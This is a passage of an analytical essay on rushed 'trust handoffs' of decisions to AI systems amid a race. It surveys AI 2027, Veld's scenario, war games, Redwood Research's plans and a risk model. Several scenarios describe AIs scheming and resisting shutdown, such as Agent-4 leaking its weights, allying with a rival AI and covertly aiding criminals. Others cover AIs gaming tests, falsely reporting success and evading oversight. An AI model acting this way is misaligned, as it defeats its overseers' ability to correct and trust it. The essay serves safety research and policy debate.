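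A handoff still follows. In April 2028 Safer-3 designs a superintelligence, Safer-4. Human researchers can't keep up, and AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. Some staff beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. The trust handoff comes about half a year later than in the race ending, for the same reason but on better evidence. Humans hand over decisions more gradually. In February the President asks Safer-3 for advice but chooses a strategy after consulting his staff and the committee. By June, AIs on both sides are steering a summit between America and China, though the committee still makes the rules for using AI in the presidential election.

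DeepCent's leaders have meanwhile gone through the same reasoning. They suspect that their AI is misaligned but see no way to slow down without falling further behind, so they choose a quick alignment method that seems promising to everyone in the room, and it fails. A hurried rival does build a misaligned superintelligence in this ending, so the outside danger is real. America survives because it has a stronger AI on its side, which it would not have had if the committee had kept Agent-4.

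The slowdown ending depends on some luck. *AI 2027* says in a note that slowing down was the better choice but that its writers don't endorse much of what follows. Kokotajlo has since admitted that the ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thinks Agent-4 would probably have found some way to resist.

### Later dates and closer rivals

In July 2025 the writers added a note saying their median forecast for an AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding was now a year and a half later. In November they explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year for human-level AI when they published the story, and that their medians had always been somewhat later. One of them, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for the coding milestone.

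The date matters less to the committee's choice than the size of OpenBrain's lead and the speed of research. A vote in 2032 would be just as hard if the rival were two months behind and research were moving at the same speed. If progress were much slower, OpenBrain would lose far less by delaying two months and could have finished its tests.

Steven Veld changes the scenario in a different way in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, written around the start of 2026. OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind, while China starts more than six months behind. Veld also lets Agent-4 fight back, makes alignment slightly easier and assumes a somewhat more competent government, so the differences in the outcome can't all be due to the closer rivals.

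The companies are in more of a hurry. NeuroMorph sells an AI that removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. The company then raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. But it deploys its next model without being able to rule out hidden misalignment, because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

Close rivals put more pressure on each company to keep a suspect AI, but they also make it easier for a government to give one up, because it has a replacement. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. After a week the results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President has it shut down. By the arithmetic given earlier, keeping an AI that is more likely than not to be scheming makes sense only if giving it up carries an even higher chance of something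 just as bad. Here the United States has another AI to fall back on, so giving up Agent-4 is much less risky.

Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allying itself with DeepCent's AI, as the intelligence agencies had feared a rogue AI might. It then publishes its own weights, the file of numbers needed to run it, and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear being left behind by America. It also secretly helps criminals, so that governments will want its help against crime. More than a dozen countries cautiously begin to use it for low-stakes tasks. As war seems nearer, many nations put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles. In Veld's story, a rogue AI causes some of the emergencies that make people willing to hand over control.

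A deal between the AIs eventually averts a war, but people permanently lose three quarters of the universe's resources. Kokotajlo found the story a little too fast and too optimistic. One reader thought Veld misjudged the public, arguing that people would forget a few hospital deaths within days and that it might take around 10,000 deaths to change policy.

### Whether people behave this way in games

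Role-playing games offer some evidence about how people might act. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep some moves secret. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI in the game, the facilitator usually rolls dice to determine whether it is safe. A game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

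When research is public in the game, the companies almost always end up racing. Those trying to reach the most advanced AI either ignore safety until the end or try to get governments to pay for it. Often more than one team reaches that level on the final turn. Each AI then needs its own dice roll, and the story ends badly if any of them is unsafe. So players regularly deploy an AI that may well be dangerous because another team is about to deploy one, which is similar to what OpenBrain's committee did.

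In quite a few games, the side falling behind attacked the leader to stop it. Governments often tried to negotiate near the end, but under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both sides. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and at least one team usually broke any agreement that was reached. The best results came when players saw the problem early, built trust and agreed on ways to check compliance. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that running the games made them much more worried that a race could lead to war.

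This is weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they say the patterns happened "often" or "in most games" instead of counting them. They also designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act, so it is less surprising that companies did.

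The players weren't typical either. Many worked in AI or were training to, and all five conference games were at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. If people like these still race, less worried people might race harder. On the other hand, players know that nobody will die if a dice roll goes against them.

The AI Futures Project runs its own exercises, about 25 of which informed *AI 2027*. It has published less about them than Gruetzemacher and colleagues have about theirs, but Kokotajlo says they quite often include a few months of geopolitical upheaval followed by a grand treaty, as in Veld's story.

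A player's account of two later exercises suggests that the result depends heavily on which government is worried. In one, a cautious and competent American government led an international pause, much as in the AI 2040 plan, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was cautious, and the American government and companies behaved as the players expected them to in real life. The United States was ahead and did not want to stop, China had nothing to offer it, and the AIs won easily. The American companies had tested their AI for blatant misbehaviour, which it carefully avoided while gathering power. This exercise began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. These are single games, so they illustrate what could happen more than how often it would.

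The research organisation RAND has run far more simulations. *"Day After" AGI Games*, from its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, describes hundreds of simulated crises caused by advanced AI and presents them mainly as a way to prepare policymakers and industry leaders.

### Experiments on relying on AI advice

Controlled experiments can measure things that games can't, but on a much smaller question. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from either a person or an AI. The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much. This levelled off among those who knew the most. A minister who has had a few briefings on AI may therefore be more inclined to over-rely on it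 than one who has had none.

Anthropic's permission experiment, described earlier, found over-reliance in a more routine setting, where testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands.

Both experiments are more relevant to what happens after the vote in *AI 2027* than to the vote itself. By the middle of 2028, officials approve nearly everything Agent-5 recommends, and people who have approved thousands of good suggestions might well do the same. The committee made a different mistake in October. Its members had heard and debated the warnings, and a majority kept Agent-4 because they were more afraid of China.

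Neither experiment tests a handoff. Researchers could test one by giving groups of officials an AI that the officials have some reason to suspect. They could tell some groups that a rival is two months behind and others that it is two years behind, then count how many in each condition keep using the AI.

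## A plan for deferring to AIs in a rush

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee has to decide about Agent-4 without a plan for handing over to an AI safely. In February 2026, Greenblatt and Stastny published a Redwood Research post advising labs in roughly that position. It makes the fullest case for a rushed handoff, which they accept only as a last resort.

They don't promise that the plan would work. In a footnote they write that a lab might go ahead even if success is unlikely, because whoever is next in line would very likely do worse. They think that if little enough time is left, it could make sense to hand decisions even to AIs that are probably scheming, as a "hail mary". The testing they recommend depends on human work that is hard to speed up, and doing it all in a few months would probably be "a huge mess".

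For most of the post, they assume that the lab has ruled out scheming by other means and focus on whether honest AIs would be good enough at the job.

Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap turns this advice into a plan for a single company. It supplements the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The roadmap is for a much worse situation, in which there is no such deal. Greenblatt and Larsen call it a very rough draft.

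### What the AIs would take over

Greenblatt and Stastny use "deferring to AIs" to mean a nearly complete handoff. The AIs would do virtually all the work of developing their successors, dealing with outside dangers and choosing a strategy. People might keep the final say on the biggest strategic decisions, with AIs advising them, but it isn't clear that this would lower the standard the AIs have to meet.

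A lab could defer to AIs gradually. It might defer to them on some tasks and keep checking them on others, or let people keep making strategic decisions until later AIs are good enough to make them.

The AIs' job is to get the world through the emergency and leave long-term questions, such as how to govern the Earth, to people. To do this, they must be *corrigible* to some group of people, perhaps part of the US government. This means they follow the group's orders, are honest with it, and don't try to stop it from changing them or shutting them down.

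Greenblatt and Stastny name five kinds of exogenous risk that the AIs would have to handle in time.

| Danger | What the AIs would do about it |
|---|---|
| Other developers' AIs become misaligned | Publish alignment methods and encourage other developers to use them |
| Hostile states | Stay ahead of them in AI, industry and military power, or slow them down |
| Terrorists misuse AI | Build defences, for example against biological weapons |
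| AI ruins people's ability to tell what is true | Nothing specific |
| Dangers unrelated to AI | Defend against them directly, since a lead over rivals would not be enough |

The second row has the most influence on how fast events move. A small lead may not be enough, because attacking can be much easier than defending. The AIs might also decide to build a successor they can't be confident of aligning, if it would soon let them slow down a dangerous rival. A lab that handed over decisions because it feared a race could therefore find its AIs choosing to race. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that building such a successor could sometimes reduce the total risk.

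The plan would involve thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI copies, each running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. Each copy would do a decade or two of work by human standards, and people would be too slow to follow most of it. The AIs would have to stay aligned throughout and avoid talking one another into strange beliefs.

The AIs are meant to match top human experts in judgement as well as ability, but those experts disagree about nearly everything important. Greenblatt and Stastny reply that an AI with judgement as good as Kokotajlo's or Anthropic's Jared Kaplan's would probably be good enough, even though the two men disagree a huge amount. Poorer judgement within this range might make the work five times slower, but they think the AIs could cope with that if they had a moderate amount of time.

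### The basin of good deference

A hurried lab won't produce perfect AIs, so the plan relies on the first AIs being good enough to improve the next ones. Greenblatt and Stastny call the range of AIs that can do this the "Basin of Good Deference", by analogy with a bowl in which a ball rolls towards the bottom from wherever it starts.

Inside the basin, AIs spend part of their effort making their successors more aligned, wiser and more competent, so each generation is better placed to do the same for the next. This extends an older idea about corrigibility, that an AI willing enough to accept correction would help its developers make it more willing. Greenblatt and Stastny think the AIs also need good judgement, because a perfectly obedient AI could still make a catastrophic mistake, such as raising capabilities faster than it can keep them safe.

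As a toy calculation, suppose each generation multiplies the flaws it inherits by some number *k*. After ten generations, about a tenth of the original flaws remain if *k* is 0.8, but there are about six times as many if *k* is 1.2. *k* probably depends on the AIs themselves, since mildly flawed AIs may notice and repair their flaws while badly flawed ones make them worse. The edge of the basin is where *k* equals one. A lab would have to judge from the first generation or two which side of the edge it was on.

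Greenblatt and Stastny feel "pretty confident" that something like the basin exists, but they don't know exactly how it works or how easy it is to enter. They can't point to an experiment in which AIs improved one another's trustworthiness over many generations. If there is no basin, AIs could still take over other tasks, but not the task of making later AIs safe to rely on. The lab would then need another way out, such as a very long pause. Greenblatt and Stastny think it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach.

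The AIs might not know how well they have these qualities either, since testing for them may be harder than improving them. The AIs could then spend far too much or far too little effort on safety.

### Paying for safety in months

Staying in the basin takes work that a reckless rival would skip. Greenblatt and Stastny treat this work as a tax, comparing the research effort needed to keep AIs of a given ability in the basin with the effort needed to reach that ability. The tax could be negligible if researchers found a method that kept working as AIs improved, or it could be ten times the effort of the capability work. They expect it to become small eventually, because AIs will make thinking plentiful and safety work gains more from extra thinking, relative to extra chips, than capability work does.

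In a race, the tax uses up a lab's lead time. Suppose a rival that ignores safety needs two months to go from the minimum handoff capability to an AI strong enough to stop everyone else. A careful lab with the same resources and a tax of 50% needs three months, so it must start at least one month ahead. With a tax of 1,000%, it needs 22 months and a lead of at least 20. These numbers are invented, but Greenblatt and Stastny also express the tax as an amount of time, and give three months of lead as an example. They have in mind a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software very quickly without needing more chips.

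The lab doesn't need all of its lead time on the day it hands over, because the AIs can try to gain more. They could negotiate with foreign rivals or sabotage them, argue for new laws, or give away their safety methods so that other developers behave more sensibly. They have to gain time at least as fast as the tax uses it up, because a treaty that arrives in the third month doesn't help if the lead runs out in the second.

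AIs could start on this work before a handoff, while people still check what they do. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap includes technology for verifying international agreements, demonstrations that show governments what the AIs can do, and weapons research. They admit that the weapons research is dangerous, partly because misaligned AIs might seize the weapons. Sabotage may slow a rival down, but a government that discovers the sabotage has more reason to hurry and less reason to sign a treaty.

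Greenblatt and Stastny put the AIs' chance of managing all this at ">90%?" (the question mark is theirs), with a lead of about one month. The figure applies only "with a good initialization", meaning that the AIs are already good enough when the lab hands over. It doesn't account for how likely a hurried lab is to get that far.

If a lab has a 50% chance of meeting the condition, and missing it always ends in catastrophe, its overall chance of success is about 45%. In the arithmetic given earlier, the estimate covers *r*, the chance that honest AIs fail to stop the outside danger, but not *p*, the chance that the AIs are scheming. Here *p* must also include the chance that the AIs are honest but not wise enough.

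The one-month figure is a personal judgement not based on any calculation. Greenblatt and Stastny expect that labs won't have a good idea of how much lead the AIs need and will have to guess when the time comes.

### Plans A to E

How rushed a lab is depends on who is willing to slow down. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted the possibilities by political will, from strong international cooperation to almost no effort, which he called Plan E.

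| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time for safety | How they would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Extensive safety work while AI improves slowly under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Safety work, then a fast and perhaps "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Getting safety research out of AIs with limited computing power, and preparing a handoff that might be safe |
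| E | Almost nobody | None | Trying to build political will |

Greenblatt's estimates of the chance of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's guesses, but the gap between them reflects how much he thinks political will matters. He still concluded that people should mostly work on making Plans C and D go better, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter a great deal.

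How much time a lab has also affects when it should slow down. In a footnote to the Redwood post, Greenblatt and Stastny advise a lab with only a little time to spend most of it at the highest capability level it can make reasonably safe. With decades available, it might be better to pause immediately and look for ways to reduce the risk without relying on AI. With about ten years, they would slow down throughout and save some of the time for the AIs after the handoff.

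A rushed handoff therefore belongs to Plans C and D. This matters when people cite the argument in public, because the person who recommends a handoff for a company that has a few months also thinks the world would be far safer if governments arranged to have ten years instead.

### The roadmap under Plan C

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap is for a company whose leaders will make large sacrifices to prevent a takeover, such as slowing down for several months. These leaders still lean towards going ahead, and would accept a large chance of takeover to improve their chances of winning. The company has a lead of one to twelve months, a slightly wider range than in Greenblatt's earlier post. The roadmap is a recommendation, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to act much less reasonably.

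The first phase, preparation, had already begun when the plan was written. This phase lasts until AIs triple the productivity of research staff, or can do nearly everything that a fairly senior research engineer at the company did in early 2025. Until then, the AIs are too weak to pose a major threat to humanity's survival or to transform safety research.

In the second phase, mitigation, both of these change. The AIs are capable enough that scheming could do serious harm, so the company checks and restricts what they do. It also tries to get as much safety research out of them as it can, and to improve their judgement on questions that are hard to check.

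By the roadmap's rough estimate, AIs would speed up safety research by a factor of about three on average as they go from multiplying the productivity of AI research staff by 3 to multiplying it by 15. One version of the estimate raises the speedup in AI research to the power of 0.6, which gives a safety research speedup of 1.9 times at the start of the period and 5.1 times at the end. Capability work therefore pulls further ahead as the AIs improve, unless the company deliberately holds it back.

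The third phase is a pause. When the AIs reach the minimum handoff capability, the company stops improving their general capabilities and spends most of its lead making them trustworthy. Greenblatt and Larsen would pause at this point rather than sooner because more capable AIs get more safety work done in each week of delay. This assumes that the company can get that far without a disaster. The company may also find it hard to tell when it is approaching that point. Larsen's 80% range for how much AIs would be speeding up AI research by then is 5 to 100 times.

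They would change the timing in some situations. If Chinese progress depended mainly on stealing American models, American companies could slow down earlier with almost no downside, because China would slow down with them. If the company's checks stopped working before the AIs reached the minimum handoff capability, stopping then would be a natural choice. Under Plan C, though, they would probably accept some risk of losing control earlier to have more time for the pause. The larger question of whether to hand over to weaker or stronger AIs depends on how fast the chance of scheming rises with capability.

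The next step is the handoff, which Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to plan and carry out deliberately. After that, the people at the company "will no longer need an overall strategy". The AIs have to keep their successors aligned while staying ahead of competitors, or find some way to stop those competitors.

The company can't spend its whole lead on the pause, because its AIs will need some of it for safety work. Suppose the company is six months ahead and pauses for all six. When it hands over to its AIs, its careless rival has equally capable ones. The company's AIs must then either skip safety work to keep up or let the rival pass them. If the company pauses for five months instead, its AIs have one month left, which Greenblatt and Stastny think might be enough.

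The company would extend the pause if it saw signs of scheming and end it sooner if it saw signs that a rival was catching up. If it saw both in the same week, as OpenBrain more or less did, it would have no safe option under the plan.

A company that has prepared its AIs badly can tell them to be very cautious and to put off building successors. Greenblatt and Stastny think this might help somewhat, but it uses up more of the company's lead over its rivals. It is useless if the AIs are scheming or lack the judgement to be cautious about the right things.

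According to the roadmap, a company that catches an AI scheming should tell the public, reconsider how it is using its AIs and use the evidence to argue for Plan A. But Greenblatt and Larsen think it very plausible that the government would remain unconvinced or be unable to coordinate a slowdown. They want companies to prepare for repeatedly catching their AIs misbehaving and having to keep using them.

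### Work that looks sound but isn't

People in AI safety use the word *slop* for AI work that looks fine on a quick reading but is wrong or empty. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes an argument by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that slop is a more typical route to catastrophe than scheming, and calls the claim plausible. In this scenario, a lab asks its AIs how to align a superintelligence and gets a convincing but wrong answer. Nobody finds the mistake, so the lab builds the superintelligence.

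Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, share a worry that *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises as "garbage-in, garbage-out". A lab wants AI's help because its staff don't know how to make powerful AI safe. If they train the AI by rewarding research they like, it will learn to repeat their mistakes. Judging research is easier than doing it, but perhaps not much easier.

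To hand over safely, the lab must be able to tell good alignment work from slop, and must build AIs whose more powerful successors will stay aligned. These are the hardest parts of aligning a superintelligence, so if the lab has solved them, it has done most of the work before the handoff. Otherwise, it is giving the unsolved problem to AIs whose answers it can't judge.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worked out the objection in detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They consider a lab that uses each generation of AIs to establish whether the next one is safe. Like Greenblatt and Stastny, they set scheming aside, but they argue that the lab could still end up confident that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe.

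One reason is that a lab can't put an AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. The lab has to test something else, such as honesty in an interview, and judge how much the result means, with no known correct answer to check that judgement against.

The lab also has to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose a misaligned AI has an even chance of passing any one safety test. If ten tests are independent, it has about a one in a thousand chance of passing them all. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same wrong assumption, in which case the AI passes every one. Its chance of passing all ten rises to about 10%, roughly a hundred times higher, even if every result is reported correctly.

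Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI mistakes will be harder to catch. Training an AI to please reviewers removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AIs also make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an AI might give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, the volume of research may be too large to check for hidden connections, and humans may be unable to understand some arguments.

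They cite some evidence that AIs already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch most such errors fairly easily today. The figures don't measure how often AIs would produce misleading work in alignment research, or how often experts would miss it.

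After a handoff, AIs that produce slop about safety could still make real progress on capabilities. Capability researchers can train a model, measure its score on a benchmark and try again, but safety researchers have no such score for whether an AI would betray them. AIs that produced slop in both fields would never become dangerous. But if the AIs made real progress on capabilities and only apparent progress on safety, faster research would make things worse.

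In defence of automated safety research, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* recommends starting with the work that people can check through experiments or formal methods. AIs could do a huge amount of this work, and the results would help to automate the conceptual part. The essay gives the approach "a real shot" but says that failure is plausible. Bowkis and colleagues would object that checkable tasks also involve many small judgements. For example, an AI that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

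Another reply is to increase capability in small steps. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, the older AIs may be able to understand and judge the newer ones. This helps with sudden surprises, but less with an error shared from the start, since each generation would learn from the last to overlook it.

Greenblatt and Stastny concede much of the objection. If companies carry on as usual, they think somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from schemers. For a careful developer with months of lead, they think more of it comes from schemers. To look for slop, they suggest studying how an AI's behaviour changes with the quality of its supervision in training. If AIs trained with poor supervision behave much worse, even the best supervision the lab can give may not be enough for tasks that nobody can check. They also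 suggest a trial run lasting a fifth as long as the real thing, although people might need months or years to judge some of the results.

They also point out that some of these worries apply equally to people. If safety researchers disagree too much for anyone to know what good judgement looks like, a lab that relied on human researchers would have the same problem. This is a fair reply to anyone who would give the work to humans, but it doesn't show that the work would go well. Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons to expect AIs to do worse than humans in this respect.

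Much of the disagreement is about how good the first AIs have to be. Greenblatt and Stastny hope to hand over to AIs that are roughly as capable as human experts and have those AIs finish the alignment work. Such AIs could find and correct the slop they inherited if the basin is wide, but if it is narrow, slop could leave them just outside it even though they appear to be inside on every test. The 90% estimate doesn't help determine whether they are inside, because it assumes they are.

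An *AI 2040* author conceded to a critic that AIs with enough philosophical skill may be very difficult to make and may not appear by default, and regretted not having thought about this more carefully. The author hopes that under Plan A many people will have years to work with AIs of about human level and make progress, but nobody would have those years under Plan C.

### Whether to call it reasonable

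Other people mainly object to how advocates talk about a handoff. In the replies to *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo told Greenblatt, "Hold the line, brother!" and then made the plea quoted earlier not to normalise handing over to untrustworthy AIs.

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree less than this suggests. Kokotajlo's post already allowed for cases where the alternatives are worse, such as an arms race on the brink of a world war, and he told Greenblatt that he didn't think they disagreed much in substance. He also co-wrote *AI 2040* with Greenblatt and others. He worries that people will start to treat a desperate gamble as good practice because somebody will probably take it.

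He wants a clear name for it so that he can tell a company that it plans to hand over to AIs as soon as possible, and that this is incredibly dangerous. He expects the company to reply that humans will still make all the important decisions. The phrase "trust handoff" would make that reply harder to give, because a company can keep every decision in human hands and still be at the mercy of its AIs.

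Greenblatt and Stastny worry that a company may deny it is deliberately deferring to AIs while it keeps training more powerful ones, because deferring sounds more frightening. The company would rely on AIs wherever that makes money, and so take on most of the risk, but it might never do the work needed to make them trustworthy on the hardest questions. A company that is open about its plan to defer can at least prepare for it.

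In the same exchange with Kokotajlo, Greenblatt said a full decision handoff needs three things to have a good chance of going well. The AIs must be wise and competent even on questions that are extremely hard to check, they must really be trying to do what people want on those questions, and they must not be seeking power for themselves. He thought the first two might be the bigger obstacles in practice, which is close to what the critics of slop believe.

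People might ignore even AIs that met all these conditions. Greenblatt and Stastny say that a company might reject its AIs' advice to slow down, or order them to go nearly as fast as possible, which would destroy some of the value of handing decisions over to them. They imagine leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of takeover, to a 20% chance with no risk. Such leaders are in a hurry because they want to win, and wiser AIs would not change that motive.

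Greenblatt and Larsen have moral doubts of their own. Their roadmap mentions that a responsible leader could stop and let itself be overtaken, and they think it quite plausible that, in hindsight, people will see this as obviously the right choice.

The case for a rushed handoff holds only if a lab can't get more time, and the people who decide whether it can will usually be the ones who want to go ahead, as they were at OpenBrain. Before handing decisions to AIs for this reason, a lab could let outsiders examine what it had offered rivals and governments in return for a delay, and how they had responded.

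## A model of when to hand off

A company that can't get more time has to decide how to use the time it has, and every week of safety testing leaves its AIs one week less to deal with the rival. A 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, reduces this trade-off to a diagram. The diagram is meant to explain why Greenblatt and his co-writers favour handing over early, to fairly weak AIs, when it might seem safer to keep checking what the AIs do.

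### Two risks and three choices

The company in the model has the same short lead as the one in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, means well and understands its situation. It wants to minimise its total risk, which the post's author simplifies to a sum:

total risk = loss-of-control risk + exogenous risk

In the model, the company's own AIs can cause a catastrophe only if they are scheming and can get past the oversight. Schemers that can't get past it don't take over, but they would probably handle the rival badly, so they still add to the exogenous risk.

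The company first trains larger models, then stops and tests the one it has, then deploys it against the outside danger. It has to choose when to stop training, how to divide the remaining time between testing and deployment, and how closely to check the deployed AIs.

| Choice | Loss-of-control risk | Exogenous risk |
|---|---|---|
| Train larger models for longer | Rises, because the AIs get better at scheming and may be more inclined to scheme | Could rise or fall, because the AIs do better work but have less time for it |
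| Test for longer | Falls, because the company has more chances to find and remove scheming | Rises, because the AIs start later |
| Check deployed AIs more closely | Falls, because schemers find it harder to act | Rises, because the AIs keep waiting for people to catch up |

Oversight can prevent good decisions as well as delay them. A chance to make a deal may pass while people are still reading the proposal, or they may reject a good idea because they can't follow it.

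During testing, the company tries to provoke its AIs into misbehaving and sets traps where they seem to have a chance of getting away with it. It might offer them rewards for admitting that they are misaligned, study their internal workings, or let them make week-long plans and see how these turn out. It then retrains the AIs based on the results, but has to avoid teaching them merely to pass its tests.

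Longer testing may not help with some schemers. In a discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, one participant imagined an AI that plans to do six-month tasks safely and defect only when people trust it to build its successor, so its conduct on the earlier tasks would reveal nothing. The participant hoped that researchers could detect such thoughts, but another asked what researchers would do next, since training against the thoughts probably wouldn't get rid of them.

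### How much work, and how fast

The case for handing decisions to AIs starts with how long the work would take people. Suppose the rival is three months from a software-only intelligence explosion. To deal with this, the company must build extremely powerful AIs, and doing so safely might require breakthroughs in machine learning and philosophy that would take human researchers decades. The post's estimate is 25 to 125 years. To finish in three months, the AIs would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people.

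The author thinks AIs with human-level judgement could manage this if nobody slowed them down, for these reasons:

| Advantage over human researchers | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Faster thinking | 50 times |
| 100,000 workers instead of 1,000 | 10 to 20 times |
| Working around the clock | 3 times |
| Better coordination, and better records of which methods work | Not estimated |

The three estimated advantages multiply to between 1,500 and 3,000, at least three times the highest speedup required. The conclusion would therefore hold even if the estimates were somewhat too high.

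The model assumes that nearly all of the work can go faster. Greenblatt and Stastny's post mentions *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. Suppose 1% of a 25-year project is spent running experiments that take a fixed time or waiting for a foreign government to reply. That 1% takes three months, which is the company's whole lead, even if the AIs do everything else instantly. For the AIs to finish the project 500 times as fast as people would, such work could make up no more than 0.2% of it. The model's list of tasks includes negotiations with rivals and governments, which tend to go at the speed of the people involved.

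The author expects a speedup of about 10 times with oversight. If the company wanted schemers to have no more than a 5% chance of taking over, people would have to read the AIs' research, monitor their reasoning, and learn the new techniques well enough to develop a feel for them, which is about as hard as doing the research. Methods such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge, might raise the speedup to 10 times but not to 100. In three months the company would get two and a half years of work, a tenth of the lowest estimate of what it needs.

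The case for giving up oversight depends heavily on this gap, and the author admits that the figure of 100 to 500 isn't based on a calculation. If the true figure is 10, overseen AIs might finish in time, and the company would not need to give up oversight.

### When handing over is the smaller risk

The post doesn't put numbers on the two risks, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose that if the company keeps checking its AIs, the exogenous risk is 40% and the loss-of-control risk is 2%, for a total of 42%. If it hands over, the AIs work faster and the exogenous risk falls to 10%. If the two risks are simply added, handing over is better only if the loss-of-control risk is then below 32%.

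Now suppose the company was wrong about its rival, and the exogenous risk with oversight was really 15%.

| | Company's estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous risk with oversight | 40% | 15% |
| Loss-of-control risk with oversight | 2% | 2% |
| Exogenous risk after handoff | 10% | 10% |
| Limit on loss-of-control risk after handoff | 32% | 7% |

If the AIs have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe once nobody is checking them, handing decisions to them raises the total risk from 17% to 30%, but the company will think it cuts the risk from 42% to 30%.

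A less dangerous rival would probably also leave less risk after a handoff. If that risk shrinks in proportion, from 10% to about 4%, the limit is 13% and the company should still have kept control. Simply adding the risks is also slightly wrong, because it double-counts the cases in which both catastrophes would have happened. Correcting for this raises the 32% limit to about 35% and barely changes the 7% limit.

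The 2% risk of losing control is the product of two estimates. For example, the AIs might have a 40% chance of scheming, and schemers might have a 5% chance of beating the oversight. Once the company removes the oversight, the risk rises to 40%, which is over the limit. A company can therefore have a good safety record with AIs under oversight even though it should not hand decisions over to them.

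A takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap. If the chance of one after the handoff is 50% and the example's other numbers stay the same, the total risk is 60%. Handing over would then make sense only if the exogenous risk with oversight were above 58%.

People disagree about how much safety work can reduce the risk. In one forum exchange, a participant guessed that a huge amount of ordinary machine learning research, done well once powerful AIs were available to study, could cut the risk of a takeover from 50% to 5%. Another replied that this was too optimistic, because the methods would tend to work or fail together. The invented example rules out a handoff in both columns at a 50% risk and allows it in both at 5%.

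The estimate of outside danger depends partly on how soon superintelligence follows once AIs do all the research at a rival lab. The model assumes it follows very quickly. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes this common inference and argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. If Reed is right, a rival that has automated its research might still be far from building anything that could take over the world, and the company could take the time to keep checking its AIs.

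### Why weaker AIs, and why sooner

After a handoff, no oversight remains to stop a scheming AI. If it controls the leading datacentre and trains its own successors, it could take over easily. So the company needs AIs that are not scheming, and the post's author thinks it is more likely to get them if it stops at a lower level of capability. Weaker AIs are worse at fooling tests, so passing one is stronger evidence that they are not scheming, and they are probably less inclined to scheme in the first place. The company also reaches that level earlier, which leaves more of its lead for testing and for the work itself.

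But AIs that are noticeably worse than people at conceptual work will go off track no matter how much time they have, because a strategy doesn't divide neatly into small tasks they could do. In the model, it is therefore best to hand off at about the minimum handoff capability.

A company could build stronger AIs and keep checking them instead of handing off decisions. AIs with superhuman judgement might do enough useful work even under strict oversight. But the company would have to train larger models, which are more likely to be scheming, so this could be riskier than using weaker AIs with less oversight.

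Greenblatt and Stastny add that stronger AIs would not save much time. Their Redwood Research post compares AIs that do the necessary work 20 times as fast as people with AIs that do it 500 times as fast. In either case, people first need at least a few months to make the handoff safe. If the preparation takes three months and the work would take people 20 months, the work is done after four months with the slower AIs and just over three with the faster ones. The slower AIs can also consider whether to hand over to a stronger successor, and give the question far more thought than people could in the same time.

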